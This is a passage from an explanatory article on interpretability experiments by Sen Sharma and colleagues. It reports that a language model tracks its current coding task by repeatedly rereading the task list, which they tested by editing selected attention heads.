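The model did not appear to store its goal while it worked. The next task became readable only after layer 40 of 64, and information can reach later text only by moving up through the layers. A stored goal could therefore have been passed along for at most 24 steps, but the goal representation lasted for well over 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task list, compares it with the code written so far and works out what remains. To test this, they made a larger set of 250 heads read a task list from another prompt, and the model switched to that prompt's task about 94% of the time. When they instead changed the heads' information about which tasks were finished,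 the model chose the predicted task 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when they altered randomly chosen heads.

In this setting, writing a goal in the prompt does work. But the experiments concern short tasks that a user has spelled out, and they do not show whether a model has acquired lasting goals of its own, such as an attraction to keys. One reason these edits worked better than the others may be that Sen Sharma and colleagues chose heads for their effect on what the model did next, whereas the less successful edits targeted activity that a probe could read. If a probe found "dock" in the robot's network, the designer would still have to change that activity and see whether the robot went somewhere else.
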